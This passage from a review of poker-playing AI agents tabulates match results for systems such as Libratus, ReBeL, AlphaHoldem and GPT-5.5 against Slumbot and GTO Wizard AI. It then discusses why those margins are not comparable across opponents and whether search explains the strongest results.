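| Libratus | perfect model | perfect model | groups of hands, bet sizes | +63 against Baby Tartanian8 | ±28 (95%) | 12 to 25 million core hours |
| ReBeL | perfect model | perfect model | bet sizes | +45 against Slumbot | ±5 (SE) | up to 128 machines with 8 graphics processors each |
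| Student of Games | perfect model | perfect model | betting options | +7 against Slumbot | ±3 | — |
| Supremus | perfect model | perfect model | bet sizes | +176 against Slumbot | ±44 | — |
| GTO Wizard AI | perfect model | perfect model | unpublished | +194 against Slumbot | ±41 (SE) | hundreds of millions of training hands |
| ARMAC | episode-only simulator | none | four actions | −460 against fold-or-call LBR | ±20 | — |
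| AlphaHoldem | episode-only simulator | none | bet sizes | +112 against Slumbot | ±16 (95%) | three days on one computer |
| MMPO | episode-only simulator | none | pot fractions, starting bet sizes | +13.5 against Slumbot | ±36.7 (probably 95%) | four days on one graphics processor |
| GPT-5.5 | no simulator | none | general training text | −132 against GTO Wizard AI | ±25 (SE) | — |
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | no simulator | none | detailed expert rules | −57 against GTO Wizard AI | ±21 (SE) | about $0.30 per hand |

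The two GPT-5.5 results are directly comparable because both come from matches against GTO Wizard AI in the same study. Six other results share Slumbot as an opponent, but they are not strictly comparable because Jackson has kept improving it. MMPO played a recent version, while ReBeL and Supremus played in 2020, before the public server existed. A win of 45 against an older version could take less skill than a draw with the current one.

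The programs also use different bet sizes. Slumbot may respond much worse to some sizes than to others, so a program can gain or lose a lot depending on which ones it uses. ARMAC's result is even harder to compare with the others, because the whole game it played allowed only four actions.

Variance reduction affects the precision of the results more than their size. GTO Wizard AI's margin of error is about what you would expect from 150,000 hands without any correction for luck, while AlphaHoldem's is far smaller despite fewer hands. Ranking the two by their listed margins of error would be misleading.

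Margins against different opponents also can't be combined to predict the result of another matchup. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 and GPT-5.5 by 132, but GPT-5.5 would not necessarily beat Slumbot by 62, because each margin depends on which mistakes one player makes and the other punishes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with Slumbot is indirect, but still describe their agents as outperforming it.

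### Does search make the difference?

Programs that search with a perfect model have the best results. Supremus and GTO Wizard AI have the largest wins against Slumbot, and DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games all beat the versions of LBR they faced. Programs that search have also beaten professionals in long matches. There is no comparable evidence that any agent without search is hard to exploit.

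The gap is smaller if the only goal is to beat Slumbot. AlphaHoldem's listed win is larger than those of ReBeL and Student of Games, and MMPO drew level after four days on one processor. Learning from experience can therefore produce a strong hold'em player with a small fraction of the computation used to train Libratus or ReBeL.

These results don't isolate the effect of search, because the programs also differ in their networks, training and computing budgets. That would require comparing the same trained agent with and without search. Libratus provides the closest comparison: adding search improved its result against Baby Tartanian8 by about 71 mbb/hand. But its blueprint came from CFR on a simplified game, and an agent that has learned from experience might gain more or less from search.

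Kubicek and colleagues found that search clearly helped policy-gradient agents in Battleship, but their experiments did not include full hold'em. The MMPO paper notes that its agent could use the same kind of search, but leaves it out because the aim was to test the learning method, not to build the strongest possible poker program.

Such a test looks feasible. If the agent searched for 10 seconds at each of three decisions per hand, 110,000 hands would take 38 days on one machine, or about a day on forty. Testing the searching agent against LBR would be harder, because LBR's calculations require what the agent would do with every private hand it might hold. DeepStack's search computes this for all hands at once, but a search that considers only the agent's actual cards would have to run over a thousand times for each decision.
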